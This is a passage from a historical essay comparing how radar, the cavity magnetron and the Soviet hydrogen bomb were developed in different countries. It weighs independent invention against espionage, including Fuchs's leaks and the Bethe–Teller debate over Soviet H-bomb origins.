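| France | June 1934 (aircraft) | 1939 | 1939, navy's coastal barriers |
| Italy | 1933, by chance | 1937 | 1941, on the battleship *Littorio* |
| Netherlands | 1935 (a metal plate) | 1938 | 1940, a few sets at The Hague |
| Japan | 1936 (aircraft) | 1941 | 1941, early-warning sets |

As with the turbojet, which country led depends on the stage of development. The Americans were first to notice the effect and to detect an aircraft with pulses, but the British were first to have a chain of stations in use. The systems in the last column also differed in capability. The French barriers and the Soviet RUS-1 used the beat method, so they could raise an alarm but could not measure range.

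### Britain: from the death ray to Daventry

In 1934 the Air Ministry set up a committee of scientists under Henry Tizard to look for better defences against bombers. Harry Wimperis, the ministry's director of scientific research, had read about a newspaper story that Germany had a radio-wave "death ray". In January 1935 he asked Watson-Watt whether such a weapon was possible, and Watson-Watt discussed it with his assistant, Arnold Wilkins.

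According to Radar Pages' *Radar Personalities*, a colleague's memoir of Watson-Watt, the calculation was for a ray that would warm a man 600 metres away by 2°C in ten minutes. If he weighed about 75 kg and had a square metre of his body facing the beam, he would have to absorb about 1,000 watts. Even with an antenna that concentrated the beam about 160-fold, each megawatt transmitted would deliver only about 35 watts to him, so the ray would need roughly 30 megawatts. The BBC's short-wave transmitter at Daventry radiated 10 kilowatts, about one three-thousandth of that. A metal aircraft would also shield its crew.

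Detection was far more practical, because a receiver can pick up a tiny fraction of a watt. Watson-Watt ended his reply by calling radio detection a "still difficult, but less unpromising" problem. Wilkins had remembered a report by Post Office engineers that aircraft disturbed their reception, according to Bournemouth University's *Four Men of Vision*, and he calculated how strong an aircraft's echo would be. Watson-Watt's memorandum of 12 February 1935 proposed measuring distance with pulses and direction with a cathode-ray direction finder. The proposal combined methods his staff already used to study the ionosphere and thunderstorms, according to *1935*, a short history from the UK Solar System Data Centre.

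The ministry proposed a £10,000 grant if the idea worked in a demonstration, according to Bournemouth University's *The Daventry Demonstration*. On 26 February a Heyford bomber flew back and forth through the beam of the Daventry transmitter. About 10 km away, Wilkins had put up two aerials and wired them so that signals arriving directly from the transmitter cancelled out. Reflections from the aircraft arrived at a different angle, so they did not cancel and moved the trace on a cathode-ray tube. Wilkins, Watson-Watt and the committee's secretary saw the trace move on three passes, with the bomber up to about 13 km away. The receiver had previously been used to measure the ionosphere, according to the Science Museum Group, which now holds it.

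The Daventry test used the beat method, which Watson-Watt later refused to count as true radar when French and American engineers had used it. The historian Yves Blanchard, writing for URSI, finds this refusal "a bit funny". The demonstration secured funding, and within four months the team had a pulse transmitter working at Orford Ness on the east coast. The Treasury provided £60,000 for five stations in December 1935 and £10 million for the full chain, called Chain Home, after a successful RAF exercise in 1937. Chain Home had 20 stations operating by Good Friday 1939, according to *Wilkins Calculations*.

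### Germany: a naval project

German radar began with the navy. In 1933 Rudolf Kühnhold, scientific director of its communications research institute in Kiel, was trying to improve underwater detection by sound and decided that radio would measure distance better. His first microwave set produced only a tenth of a watt and failed. He asked Telefunken, Germany's largest radio company, for a stronger tube. Wilhelm Runge, a researcher there, told him there weren't any, though Runge was himself experimenting with very short waves. Kühnhold then went to two radio amateurs, who founded GEMA in January 1934 to do the work.

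In June 1934, GEMA detected a steamer 2 km away using a Philips magnetron, an earlier type without cavities that gave about 70 watts. In October an aircraft happened to fly through the beam and produced strong reflections. But the engineers could not keep the transmitter's signal out of the receiver, so Kühnhold switched to pulses, which solve the problem because the transmitter is off when the echo comes back.

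In May 1935 the new set detected woods 15 km away across a bay but had trouble detecting a nearby ship. After GEMA rebuilt the receiver, it tracked ships at 8 km. The set could measure distance to within 50 metres, which required timing echoes to within a third of a microsecond. Its demonstration to the navy's commander, Admiral Erich Raeder, is usually dated to September 1935, but the Naval Historical Society of Australia puts it in May, a month before the first pulse echoes at Orford Ness. On either date, the German engineers were at least as far along as the British.

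Two other German companies, Telefunken and Lorenz, soon had radar projects. Runge, at Telefunken, detected an aircraft with his own equipment in 1935, and his work led to the Würzburg, a precise radar for aiming anti-aircraft guns. Late that year Lorenz, Telefunken's main rival, found out what Runge was doing, and the news was evidently enough to prompt Lorenz to start its own project.

### What the teams knew of one another

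In URSI's special section on early radar, the editors conclude that each country worked practically alone until Britain began sharing its technology. Their radars also used very different wavelengths. Chain Home used 10 to 13 metres because its engineers started from existing short-wave transmitters. GEMA settled on about 50 cm for ships and 2.4 metres for aircraft, and the main Soviet sets used about 4 metres. These differences make copying unlikely, as do those between Whittle's and von Ohain's engines.

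The documentary evidence is weaker, because many of the original records in Germany and Italy were lost to fire or deliberately destroyed during the war, and patriotic authors have filled some of the gaps. The editors reject as completely false the persistent story that Marconi built the world's first radar station in 1935. Felix Yanovsky, who wrote the Soviet chapter, calls the early Soviet work "absolutely independent", but he relies partly on memoirs in which he himself detects "Soviet patriotism". The dates support his claim. On 3 January 1934, more than a year before the Daventry test, Yuri Korovin, an engineer in Leningrad, detected a seaplane at 600 to 700 metres with a 0.2-watt transmitter.

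The teams did share a scientific literature, and one article in it hinted at radar. In 1933 three Bell engineers described how aircraft disturbed their radio signals and suggested using the effect to detect planes. The US Navy's researchers, who had been studying the same effect in secret since 1930, responded by applying for a patent, according to Invention & Technology's *The Road To Radar*. In France the article restarted a stalled project. Pierre David, an engineer at the national radio laboratory, had proposed detecting aircraft by reflected waves in 1928, but his superiors did nothing for years. David already knew the principle, but once the Bell engineers had noticed the effect by accident, nobody could keep claiming it was too weak to detect. The War Ministry ordered tests in January 1934, and they succeeded in June.

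Secrecy also caused duplication inside countries. Two British Army researchers proposed detecting ships with radio pulses in 1931, and the War Office ignored them. William Blair, who directed the US Army's signal laboratories, was considering pulses in 1935, apparently without knowing that the US Navy had used them to detect an aircraft in December 1934. If two services of one government could fail to learn of each other's work, it is easier to believe that Germany and Britain did too.

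From 1939, radar spread mainly through countries sharing it with their allies. Britain briefed its dominions early that year, and South African scientists had their own set working by December, after three months. A French mission visited British laboratories in April and came back stunned. Within days, France ordered 13 fixed stations and nearly 40 mobile ones. Deliveries were due to start in September 1940, but Germany had occupied Paris by then. Germany shared much less with its allies. Hungary and Italy got almost no technical information, so their engineers had to work out most of it themselves. Japan did receive a Würzburg radar and its documents by submarine.

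### Why similar sets were not equally useful

A radar station measures the bearing and distance of aircraft, and people have to turn those measurements into orders before the bombers arrive. Britain built an organisation to do this at the same time as it built the stations. Operators telephoned each sighting to a filter room at the headquarters of RAF Fighter Command, where staff decided which reports referred to the same aircraft and combined them into a single track. Headquarters passed the tracks to regional groups, whose commanders chose which squadrons to send, and controllers at local airfields directed the fighters by radio. Since the stations faced out to sea, volunteers in the Observer Corps followed the raids inland by eye and ear. The RAF could therefore keep its fighters on the ground until it needed them, instead of wearing out pilots on patrols.

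Chain Home was fairly crude, with towers over 300 feet high and long waves that gave poor precision. But by 1939 it could detect an aircraft flying at 15,000 feet from about 150 miles away (Redhead, 2001, *The Invention of the Cavity Magnetron and Its Introduction into Canada*). A 200 mph bomber would take 45 minutes to cover that distance, although raids from northern France gave less warning because they crossed less sea.

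France had David's barriers but no such organisation. In the 1935 trials the barriers detected every aircraft in the test area, but a specialised team needed up to an hour and a half to work out each one's speed and direction. A 200 mph bomber could fly 300 miles in that time. Money went mainly to sound locators, which many air force officers still preferred. In 1939 the air defence staff could not agree whether the barriers should warn of raids at the border or guide fighters nearer Paris. Blanchard found no record of where the alarms went or how anyone used them.

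The Soviet radar programme lost people to Stalin's purge, which reached the air defence command in 1937. The command's chief was executed, and Pavel Oshchepkov, one of the first advocates of pulse radar, spent the next ten years in labour camps. Soviet institutes had also worked for several years on continuous-wave sets for anti-aircraft guns, none of which was good enough to adopt.

Good radar could be useless if its reports were handled badly. On 7 December 1941, a US Army radar in Hawaii detected the Japanese aircraft approaching Pearl Harbor nearly an hour before they attacked. The operators telephoned a report, but the officer who took the call assumed the aircraft were American bombers due that morning.

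Merrill Skolnik, an American radar engineer, argued that Britain and the United States did better because civilians directed their military research, while officers controlled it in Germany, Japan and Italy. URSI's editors treat this as a winner's view, and point out that Germany had some of the world's most advanced radar when the war began. Skolnik's explanation also concerns how countries developed radar rather than how they used it, so it can't account for Pearl Harbor. Circumstances also helped Britain in the summer of 1940, when it was defending itself against bombers, as it had built Chain Home to do. Germany was attacking and had less use for an early-warning chain.

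### The cavity magnetron

All these sets needed a large antenna to form a narrow beam. The width of a radar beam depends on the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna, so a dish one metre across gives a beam of about 6 degrees at a wavelength of 10 cm. At 1.5 metres, the wavelength of Britain's first airborne radar, the same beam would need an antenna 15 metres across. Without one, the radar sent waves in all directions, and echoes from the ground hid any target farther away than the aircraft's own height. In 1939 Mark Oliphant, a physicist at the University of Birmingham, was looking for a tube that would produce a kilowatt at 10 cm, far more than existing tubes could.

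A cavity magnetron is a copper block with a hole through the middle and several smaller cavities opening off it. A heated cathode in the central hole gives off electrons, and a magnet makes them circle instead of flying straight to the copper. As the electrons sweep past the openings, they cause electrical oscillations in the cavities, much as blowing across the neck of a bottle produces a note. The size of the cavities determines the wavelength.

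John Randall and Harry Boot joined Oliphant's project late, after their colleagues had taken the promising work. They settled the basic design of their tube in one afternoon in November 1939, though they were not the first to invent such a device. On 21 February 1940 it produced 400 watts at 9.8 cm and burned out the car headlamp bulbs they connected to it.

| Inventor | Country | Date | Result |
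|---|---|---|---|
| Samuel | United States | Patent filed 1934 | Four cavities; no known output |
| Hollmann | Germany | Patent filed 1935 | Four cavities; no known output |
| Alekseev and Malyarov | Soviet Union | 1936–37 | 300 watts at 9 cm |
| Engberg | Germany | Patent filed 1938 | Four and eight cavities; no known output |
| Nakajima | Japan | April 1939 | 500 watts at 10 cm |
| Randall and Boot | Britain | February 1940 | 400 watts at 9.8 cm |

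Redhead thinks Randall and Boot almost certainly knew of none of these. In a 1984 letter, Randall admitted that they had known about magnetrons in general but said the idea for the cavities came from reading Hertz. *Summary of Magnetron Development* finds this believable, since Randall had previously worked on fluorescent lamps. Randall and Boot also drew on the klystron, an American cavity tube that Oliphant had seen at Stanford in 1938. The Soviet results could not have helped them, because those were first published in April 1940, in Russian.

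### How the British tube got its power

The Birmingham prototype was a laboratory device, with sealing-wax joints, a permanent connection to a vacuum pump and a very large magnet. Eric Megaw, who led magnetron research at the General Electric Company (GEC) in Wembley, made it into a device an aircraft could carry. He redesigned it for a small permanent magnet, cooled it with air instead of water and ran it in pulses. Ciardiello reconstructs this work in *The development of the British cavity magnetron*, using one of GEC's first test magnetrons and the company's records, and argues that without Megaw the invention might have remained a curiosity.

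Part of Megaw's solution came from Gutton, at the French company SFR. In a magnetron some electrons fly back and strike the cathode, and at high power they quickly wore out Megaw's tungsten filament. Gutton had replaced the filament in his own magnetron with a thick cylinder coated in oxide. The coating survived the bombardment, which even helped by knocking extra electrons out of it. Megaw and Gutton had exchanged ideas for years. In early May 1940, shortly before the German army broke through in France, Gutton's colleague Maurice Ponte took two of the tubes to Wembley, but the British did not tell him about the cavities.

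Blanchard and colleagues report that Megaw's tube produced 3 kilowatts with a tungsten filament and 15 with an oxide cathode. Redhead gives 5 kilowatts for the oxide version at the beginning of July, and it reached 100 kilowatts by September. The British tube that changed the war was therefore invented independently, but an important component, the oxide cathode, was obtained from others.

### The gift and the capture

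After the fall of France, Tizard proposed offering Britain's military secrets to the United States in return for help with technology and production. British officials hesitated, partly because they feared the magnetron would reach German intelligence (Brittain, 1985, *The Magnetron and the Beginnings of the Microwave Age*). Churchill gave final approval on 9 August 1940. The physicist Edward Bowen chose the best of Megaw's tubes, number 12, and it crossed the Atlantic in a black metal box with the blueprints.

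At Bell Laboratories on 6 October, the magnetron produced 15 kilowatts, ten times the power of the best American triodes, at five times the frequency. Bell's engineers then X-rayed it and found eight cavities instead of the six in the drawings, because Megaw had changed the design just before Bowen collected the tube. They copied the eight-cavity version. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) set up a laboratory to build radars around the magnetron, and by Brittain's count it produced more than 100 systems. GEC and another British firm had made about 2,000 magnetrons by the end of 1941, whereas the American company Raytheon later made up to 2,400 a day.

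The Allies kept the magnetron away from German territory until 1943. That February, a bomber carrying one crashed near Rotterdam, and German engineers recovered an almost complete radar. They copied the magnetron almost exactly, but German production began only in 1944, too late to matter much. The Royal Navy had magnetron radar at sea in 1941, so Britain fielded microwave radar about three years before Germany.

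It is uncertain how much the capture taught German engineers. Redhead says that Germany had done no work on cavity magnetrons and that the find astonished its engineers. But Telefunken owned Hollmann's and Engberg's patents, and Blanchard and colleagues cite a German report of May 1943 according to which the company already knew the principle well from the Leningrad work. The report dates from three months after the crash, so it doesn't prove that the engineers had taken the idea seriously before then, but the patents show that the idea was available. The Germans lacked a finished tube to copy and proof that the design could produce kilowatts, and the wreck gave them both.

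### Why the earlier inventors gained less

Randall and Boot's first tube was no more powerful than Nakajima's and only slightly more powerful than the Soviet one. But over the next six months, Megaw raised its power more than tenfold and made it easy to manufacture. He could do so partly because Randall and Boot had made the copper block the wall of the vacuum chamber. Other designs generally put the block inside a glass tube, which made it harder to cool and required a wider gap between the magnet's poles. British engineers also had an exact target, a customer in the armed forces, and an experienced manufacturer that joined the work within weeks.

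Samuel's patent described a magnet that could produce only weak fields, and nobody knows whether he built a working tube. Alekseev and Malyarov could not increase their tube's power without burning out the cathode, a problem that Gutton solved in France. No Soviet radar appears to have used their tube, and the German invasion of 1941 forced the main Soviet radar laboratories to evacuate.

Japan came closest to matching the British cavity magnetron. Its navy used a cavity magnetron with pulses of about 6 kilowatts in the Type 22 radar, on a few large ships and submarines. In 1941 Japanese engineers also built an all-metal version much like the British one, but they lacked the magnet material and the factories to produce it in quantity. In 1953 Nakajima saw a British magnetron from 1940 in a London museum and at first could not tell it from his own.

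## The Soviet hydrogen bomb and the dispute over its origin

The Soviet hydrogen bomb is harder to classify than the turbojet or radar because Soviet spies obtained American work on the subject. That work dated from 1946 or earlier, and the Americans later abandoned most of it. Historians largely agree that the first type of hydrogen bomb the Soviet Union tested, in August 1953, was an original Soviet design. The second type, tested in November 1955, used a principle that the United States had discovered in 1951, and weapons designers and historians have offered at least six explanations of how Soviet physicists arrived at it.

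### The American route to 1951

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. A hydrogen bomb also uses fusion, the joining of light nuclei, and in the 1940s only an atomic explosion could produce the temperatures that fusion needs. According to Chadwick (2026), in *The spark of the Super*, the physicist Enrico Fermi first suggested using an atomic bomb to set off fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. His colleague Edward Teller spent most of the next decade on a design later called the Classical Super, in which an atomic bomb would ignite one end of a long tube of deuterium and fusion would spread to the other end. In principle, lengthening the tube could increase the size of the explosion without limit.

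In 1950 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and others calculated that the design would not work. Lighting the tube would take far more tritium, a scarce form of hydrogen, than Teller had assumed, and the deuterium would probably lose heat faster than fusion could replace it. Early in 1951 Ulam proposed using an atomic bomb to compress a separate fusion stage. Teller then proposed compressing it with the bomb's radiation instead of its shock wave. They described both versions in a report dated 9 March 1951. The United States tested the radiation version on 1 November 1952 with a device called Mike, which released as much energy as 10 million tons of TNT (10 megatons). Mike was the size of a small building, so it wasn't yet a weapon.

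One part of this solution dated from 1946. Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who gave Moscow the design of the atomic bomb, and the mathematician John von Neumann had proposed using radiation to compress a small quantity of fuel, but only to ignite the Classical Super. Fuchs left for Britain that June, and nobody at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, saw until 1951 that radiation could drive the main stage of a bomb.

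### What Fuchs gave the Soviet Union

Soviet physicists thought of using fusion without help from spies. In September 1945 Yakov Frenkel wrote to Igor Kurchatov, who directed the Soviet atomic programme, suggesting that an atomic explosion might fuse light nuclei and release still more energy. Frenkel could not have known that Kurchatov was already receiving intelligence on similar American work, according to German Goncharov in *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program*. Goncharov is the main source for the Soviet side of this story. He explains in *Thermonuclear Milestones* that he joined the project in 1952, helped to develop the bomb of 1955, and later wrote the project's history from Russian government files. Holloway notes in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* that foreign scholars had no access to the presidential archive on which Goncharov relied, although Russia has since published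 many of the documents.

The first detailed intelligence was a message from Fuchs in September 1945 describing the Classical Super. A month later *The Times* reported a speech by Mark Oliphant, whose Birmingham laboratory had produced the cavity magnetron. Oliphant said a bomb a hundred times more powerful than those dropped on Japan was now possible. Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief who oversaw the atomic project, sent a physicist to Copenhagen to ask Niels Bohr about it. Bohr, who had worked with the Americans, told him that a bomb made of some new substance was "unreal".

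In December 1945 four Soviet physicists, including Yakov Zeldovich, presented a plan for burning deuterium in a tube. In *The first dozen years of the history of ITEP Theoretical Physics Laboratory* (2012), a later member of one of their institutes thinks the idea probably came from intelligence, but believes the team did the detailed calculations itself. Zeldovich began leading a small group on this design, which they called the Tube, in June 1946.

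Fuchs met a Soviet intelligence officer, Aleksandr Feklisov, in London in September 1947. Feklisov brought ten questions, and the first was about the superbomb. But he was not a physicist and could report Fuchs's spoken answers only roughly. On 13 March 1948 Fuchs handed over documents instead. They described the Classical Super in detail, including the igniter that worked by radiation. Goncharov names Feklisov as the officer who received them. But Vladimir Barkovsky, a former Soviet intelligence chief, said at a 1996 conference that he had collected them himself, according to De Geer (2018) in *Tales of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*. The two accounts agree on the date and on what Fuchs gave away. Fuchs later falsely told the FBI that he had not passed on the radiation idea.

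Soviet leaders took the documents as proof that the Americans were making a major effort, although the documents described work from 1946 and President Truman did not order a major effort until 1950. Stalin received a translation on 20 April. On 10 June 1948 the government ordered the Physics Institute in Moscow to set up, within 48 hours, a second theoretical group under Igor Tamm to check and improve Zeldovich's calculations. The same order provided better housing for the people involved, including a separate room for Andrei Sakharov, a junior member of Tamm's group.

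Almost nobody was allowed to read what Fuchs had sent. Zeldovich had permission to use the 1948 documents, but his assistants in Moscow and Tamm's group did not. In March 1949 Yuli Khariton, the scientific head of the weapons laboratory, asked Beria to let Tamm see some American measurements of how readily deuterium and tritium fuse. Two officials objected that this would show the documents to "extra" people. Tamm received the measurements on 27 April, with no mention of their source, twelve days after an American journal had published similar ones.

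The few who did read the documents missed the most important idea in them. Khariton noted in 1948 that several points about the igniter were "so far not quite clear". Goncharov's *The Race Accelerates* shows that by 1950 Khariton's laboratory had chosen a simpler way of lighting the Tube and kept Fuchs's method as a backup. American researchers returned to a similar igniter in October 1949 and used it in an experimental explosion called George in 1951. Teller's breakthrough extended the idea they were working on for George. The Soviet laboratory had had the same hint since 1948 but did no work on it.

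### The Layer Cake

Sakharov soon decided that the Tube was unpromising. In September and October 1948 he worked out a different design, with alternating layers of uranium and fusion fuel. He called it Sloika, after a layered pastry, and it is usually called the Layer Cake in English. That December Vitaly Ginzburg, another member of Tamm's group, suggested a better fuel, the solid compound lithium deuteride. In his first report on the design, in January 1949, Sakharov described an atomic bomb at the centre as the simplest way to set it off. That June he saw the plans of the first Soviet atomic bomb, a copy of the American one, and the group turned to compressing a ball of layers with conventional explosives. Sakharov still kept state secrets when he wrote his memoirs, and he referred to the layers and the fuel only as the First and Second Ideas.

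Teller had thought of a similar layered bomb in 1946, called the Alarm Clock, but had lost interest because its power could not be increased indefinitely. There is fairly good evidence that Sakharov did not get the idea from him. Tamm's group had no access to intelligence, and no known Soviet intelligence report described the layers. The closest thing to a leak is an October 1947 report that mentioned lithium as a possible fuel. Goncharov thinks this may have come from Teller's work. An American science magazine had also proposed combining fission and fusion fuel in July 1948, but did not mention layers.

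The Soviet government treated the hydrogen bomb as research until Truman announced on 31 January 1950 that the Americans were going ahead with theirs. A Soviet committee discussed the bomb within four days, and on 26 February the government ordered the laboratory to build the Layer Cake and to continue work on the Tube. News of the Mike test led to another push. On 2 December 1952 Beria wrote that the Americans had apparently carried out tests "related to devices of this type", meaning the Layer Cake, and told Kurchatov to get every leading physicist behind the project. Mike was nothing like a Layer Cake, so Beria's informants evidently knew about the test but not how the device worked.

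The Soviet premier, Georgy Malenkov, announced on 8 August 1953 that the United States no longer had a monopoly on the hydrogen bomb. According to the Nuclear Museum, the Soviet Union did not test one until four days later, when it detonated the Layer Cake on top of a tower. The bomb had a yield of 400 kilotons, about 20 times that of the Nagasaki bomb, and unlike the American Mike device, it could fit in an aircraft.

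American experts have often denied that the Layer Cake was a true hydrogen bomb, since most of its energy came from fission. But so did most of Mike's, as Wellerstein and Geist (2017) point out in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*. The stronger objection is that chemical explosives could not compress a much larger Layer Cake well enough. Soviet designers tried for two years to make an affordable version that an aircraft could carry and that would yield more than a megaton, and gave up when they found a better design.

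### From the Layer Cake to the Third Idea

The better design was a two-stage bomb. In January 1949, two years before Ulam made his proposal, Sakharov had written that an additional atomic charge might compress the Layer Cake before it went off. He did nothing more with the idea for five years. In 1952 Viktor Davidenko, a physicist at the weapons laboratory, began pressing the theorists to look for a two-stage design. Zeldovich's plan of work for 1953 included a study of "atomic compression".

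Other projects hindered progress. After the 1953 test, Sakharov promised the government a more powerful single-stage bomb, a promise he later regretted. A decree that November obliged his colleagues to work on it even after they had lost faith in it. In December, after seven years of calculations, they concluded that the Tube would never work.

On 14 January 1954 Zeldovich and Sakharov sent Khariton a memo with a sketch of an atomic bomb and a Layer Cake inside one heavy casing. They expected gas from the first explosion to flow across and compress the second stage. They noted that more than half of the atomic bomb's energy starts out as radiation, but wrote, "We disregard the first period". Their sketch had the arrangement of a two-stage bomb, but they had set aside the part of the process that would make it work. Goncharov recalls that nobody was enthusiastic, because the theorists doubted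 that gas could compress the second stage.

The United States exploded a bomb of about 15 megatons, called Bravo, on 1 March 1954. Its fallout injured the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and caused an international scandal. According to Goncharov, Soviet physicists reasoned that the Americans had found an effective design, which could not be a Tube or a Layer Cake and so must have two stages. In March or April they arrived at the Third Idea, that radiation from the first stage could compress the second.

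The laboratory decided in December 1954 to build a test bomb. An aircraft dropped it on 22 November 1955, and it released 1.6 megatons. The designers had halved its power to protect people living nearby.

### How long the American lead lasted

| Stage | United States | Soviet Union | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation as an igniter | 1946 | March 1948, from Fuchs | About 2 years |
| Layered bomb | 1946 | Autumn 1948 | About 2 years |
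| Compression by an atomic bomb | Winter 1950–51 | January 1949 | About −2 years |
| Two stages driven by radiation | March 1951 | March or April 1954 | 3 years |
| First large explosion using fusion | November 1952 | August 1953 | 9 months |
| First two-stage test | November 1952 | November 1955 | 3 years |
| First hydrogen bomb dropped from an aircraft | 1956 | November 1955 | Negative; some months |

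The Soviet Union was three years behind the United States both in discovering the principle used in Mike and in testing a device based on it. The gap stayed the same because each country took about 20 months to get from the principle to an explosion. People who wanted to show that the Soviet Union was close behind used to quote the shorter interval between Mike and the Layer Cake. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war, rejected this comparison in *Sakharov's H-bomb* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1990) because the two devices worked differently.

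The American lead then shrank much faster than the three-year gap suggests. The Soviet Union had already made lithium deuteride on an industrial scale for the Layer Cake and had learned to calculate how such a fuel burns, so its first two-stage device was a bomb that an aircraft could drop. The United States had used liquid deuterium in Mike and needed further tests to reach the same point.

Both countries also found the principle soon after giving up on the Tube, the Americans within about a year and the Soviets within four months. Gorelik (2020), in *“Different minds” in the jigsaw puzzle of H-bomb story*, argues that the Tube had to be ruled out before anyone looked seriously at other designs. If he is right, some of the information Fuchs supplied harmed the Soviet project, because it helped keep Zeldovich's group working on the Tube for more than three years after the Americans had found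 the flaw.

### Bethe against Teller

American physicists were arguing about this before either country had tested a hydrogen bomb. In May 1952 Bethe wrote a secret history of the programme for the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. Hirsch and Mathews obtained a censored version and quoted it at length in *The H-Bomb* (1990). Bethe argued that by 1950 every important point of the 1946 programme had turned out to be wrong, so a Soviet programme that relied on Fuchs "must have led to the same failure". He thought the breakthrough of 1951 had depended on accidents, such as the choice of one igniter over two others for the George test and the timing of Ulam's suggestion. He wrote that it would be "a most remarkable coincidence" if the Russians had followed a similar path.

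Teller replied in August that the main principle of radiation implosion dated from 1946 and had come up at a conference that spring, which Fuchs, but not Bethe, had attended. He considered the 1951 breakthrough only a slight change to what Los Alamos physicists had known in 1946, and concluded that the Soviet Union might be ahead.

The technical dispute was also political. If Teller was right, J. Robert Oppenheimer and the other scientists who had opposed a crash programme in 1949 had put the country in danger, whereas if Bethe was right, they had been sensible to doubt a design that did not work. Both men repeated their positions in 1954 at the hearing on Oppenheimer's security clearance. Unusually for a dispute over credit, Bethe called Teller's idea "a stroke of genius", while Teller said that it was "neither a great achievement nor a brilliant one".

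The Soviet documents support Bethe and Teller on different points. Bethe was right that Fuchs's information would not lead straight to a working bomb. As Holloway notes, Soviet physicists worked in vain on the Tube until early 1954. Teller was right that Fuchs had given away radiation implosion. He was probably also right that other good physicists could find the remaining step if they looked for it, though that step was larger than he claimed, since it took his own laboratory five years.

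The disagreement also affects how suspicious the Soviet success looks. If Bethe was right that the discovery was a freak event, it is hard to believe that it happened twice in three years without a leak. Teller's view makes a second discovery unsurprising. Bethe later looked for a leak and thought he had found one in the fallout from the Mike test.

### Did the fallout give it away?

An explosion in the atmosphere scatters debris around the world, and a rival can collect it. Hirsch and Mathews argue that the heavy isotopes in Mike's debris would have shown a competent laboratory that the fusion fuel had been enormously compressed, the crucial fact missing from Fuchs's reports. Bethe agreed, and told them that the Soviet Union would have needed about three years to analyse the debris and build a bomb. Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, also thought it "very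 probable" that the Soviet bomb would have come much later without the American test.

Fallout can reveal how a bomb was designed. American scientists worked out a good deal about the Layer Cake from its fallout in 1953, and Bethe said British scientists had told him that debris from Soviet tests gave them the key to their own bomb. Before the Mike test, Vannevar Bush, who had organised American science during the war, urged the government to postpone it, partly because he thought it would help the Russians.

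But Hirsch and Mathews admit that they do not know whether the Soviet Union made use of the debris, and most of the evidence that has emerged since counts against their argument. Soviet work on two-stage designs began in 1952, before Mike. Sakharov had already suggested compression by an atomic bomb in 1949, so he could have learned from the debris only that this was worth pursuing, not that radiation did the compressing. In January 1954, more than fourteen months after Mike, he and Zeldovich still planned to use gas for the compression. Holloway reads Goncharov's documents as evidence that the Soviet designers learned nothing of interest from the test.

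Hirsch told the New York Times, for *Spy's Role in Soviet H-Bomb Now Discounted* (1990), that Sakharov, when asked, also said the Soviets had taken great interest in fallout but had not learned from it how to build the bomb. A Soviet physics journal published a translation of the fallout article in 1991, hoping to provoke the weapons designers into replying. They replied five years later, after secrecy rules were relaxed, in Khariton, Adamskii and Smirnov's *On the making of the Soviet hydrogen (thermonuclear) bomb* (1996).

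### Was there another spy?

Thomas Reed, who had designed weapons under Teller, and Danny Stillman claimed in their book *The Nuclear Express* that the Soviet Union got the secret of the hydrogen bomb from a spy at Los Alamos who was not Fuchs and whom nobody has publicly identified. Reed reasonably asked why the 1946 idea would suddenly help Soviet physicists in 1954, when American physicists had it for five years before they saw how to use it. He thought there must have been new information that year.

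According to the Bend Bulletin's *Did a spy at Los Alamos give Soviets the H-bomb?* (2009), the main clue he and Stillman offered was that Russian scientists disagreed over who deserved the credit, and some of them said espionage had played a part. Historians the newspaper consulted found the case sketchy but worth investigating.

Lev Feoktistov, who worked closely with Zeldovich, had a milder suspicion that two physicists as able as Zeldovich and Sakharov could have got the Third Idea from a few words passed on by a well-placed spy. He remembered the idea arriving suddenly, and he never heard either man claim it. But Gorelik, in Scientific American, quotes him as saying that there were "neither drawings nor accurate data from the outside".

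Feoktistov's impression deserves some weight because he was there, but it isn't evidence of a spy, since people's own ideas can also come suddenly. The uncertainty over credit is also weak evidence. The opinions Chadwick collected from American participants ranged from giving Teller all the credit to giving it all to Ulam, and nobody concludes from this that the Americans stole the design. Even if there was no second spy, Zeldovich had a reason to keep quiet, because he could hardly explain the origin of the idea without mentioning the secret report he had read in 1948.

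No document has turned up to support a later leak. Wellerstein and Geist add that Soviet designers were unsure whether American bombs used the same principle even after they had developed their own, which would be strange if a spy had described one to them. They also argue that the Russian security services would have claimed credit by now if they could, because doing so would have discredited Sakharov, who became the country's best-known dissident. The services have disputed credit for nuclear weapons with Russian scientists since the early 1990s, so they have had many chances to make the claim. The services might still be protecting an agent, but that looks less and less likely after seventy years.

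In January 1953 the American physicist John Wheeler lost a secret document about the hydrogen bomb, and the FBI never found it. Gorelik does not think the document contributed to the Soviet bomb. The memo of January 1954 supports him, because it shows that two of the leading Soviet designers still did not understand the role of radiation a year after the document disappeared.

### The report in the safe

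Goncharov holds that Soviet scientists discovered the two-stage design independently. He acknowledges that Fuchs's report contained its key principle, but argues that nobody understood it for six years and that Bravo then made the scientists think again. He worked in Sakharov's group in the spring of 1954, so he can describe the change of mood at first hand, but he also took part in the achievement he is defending. Goncharov thinks the search began when Soviet scientists noticed how much more powerful Bravo was than the Layer Cake. Gorelik objects that there is no record of anyone in the Soviet project noticing this in 1954. The objection seems too strict, since people around the world were talking about Bravo, but no surviving document describes how the discovery happened.

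Gorelik, a historian who wrote a biography of Sakharov, gives him more of the credit. In this version, Sakharov never saw the 1948 report but worked out for himself that the flash from an atomic bomb could compress the second stage evenly. He took the idea to Zeldovich, who recognised what he had failed to appreciate six years earlier. Zeldovich and a younger colleague, Yuri Trutnev, then added details from the report without saying where they came from. This would explain a puzzling passage in Sakharov's memoirs, in which he plainly claims the first two ideas but says several people apparently had the third at the same time.

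Gorelik's best evidence is another passage, in which Sakharov says that it had only recently occurred to him that the Tube was based on intelligence. Someone who had read Fuchs's report would have known this for decades. Sakharov's colleague Yuri Romanov also remembered the Third Idea beginning with a meeting where Sakharov told the theorists how well heavy walls reflect radiation.

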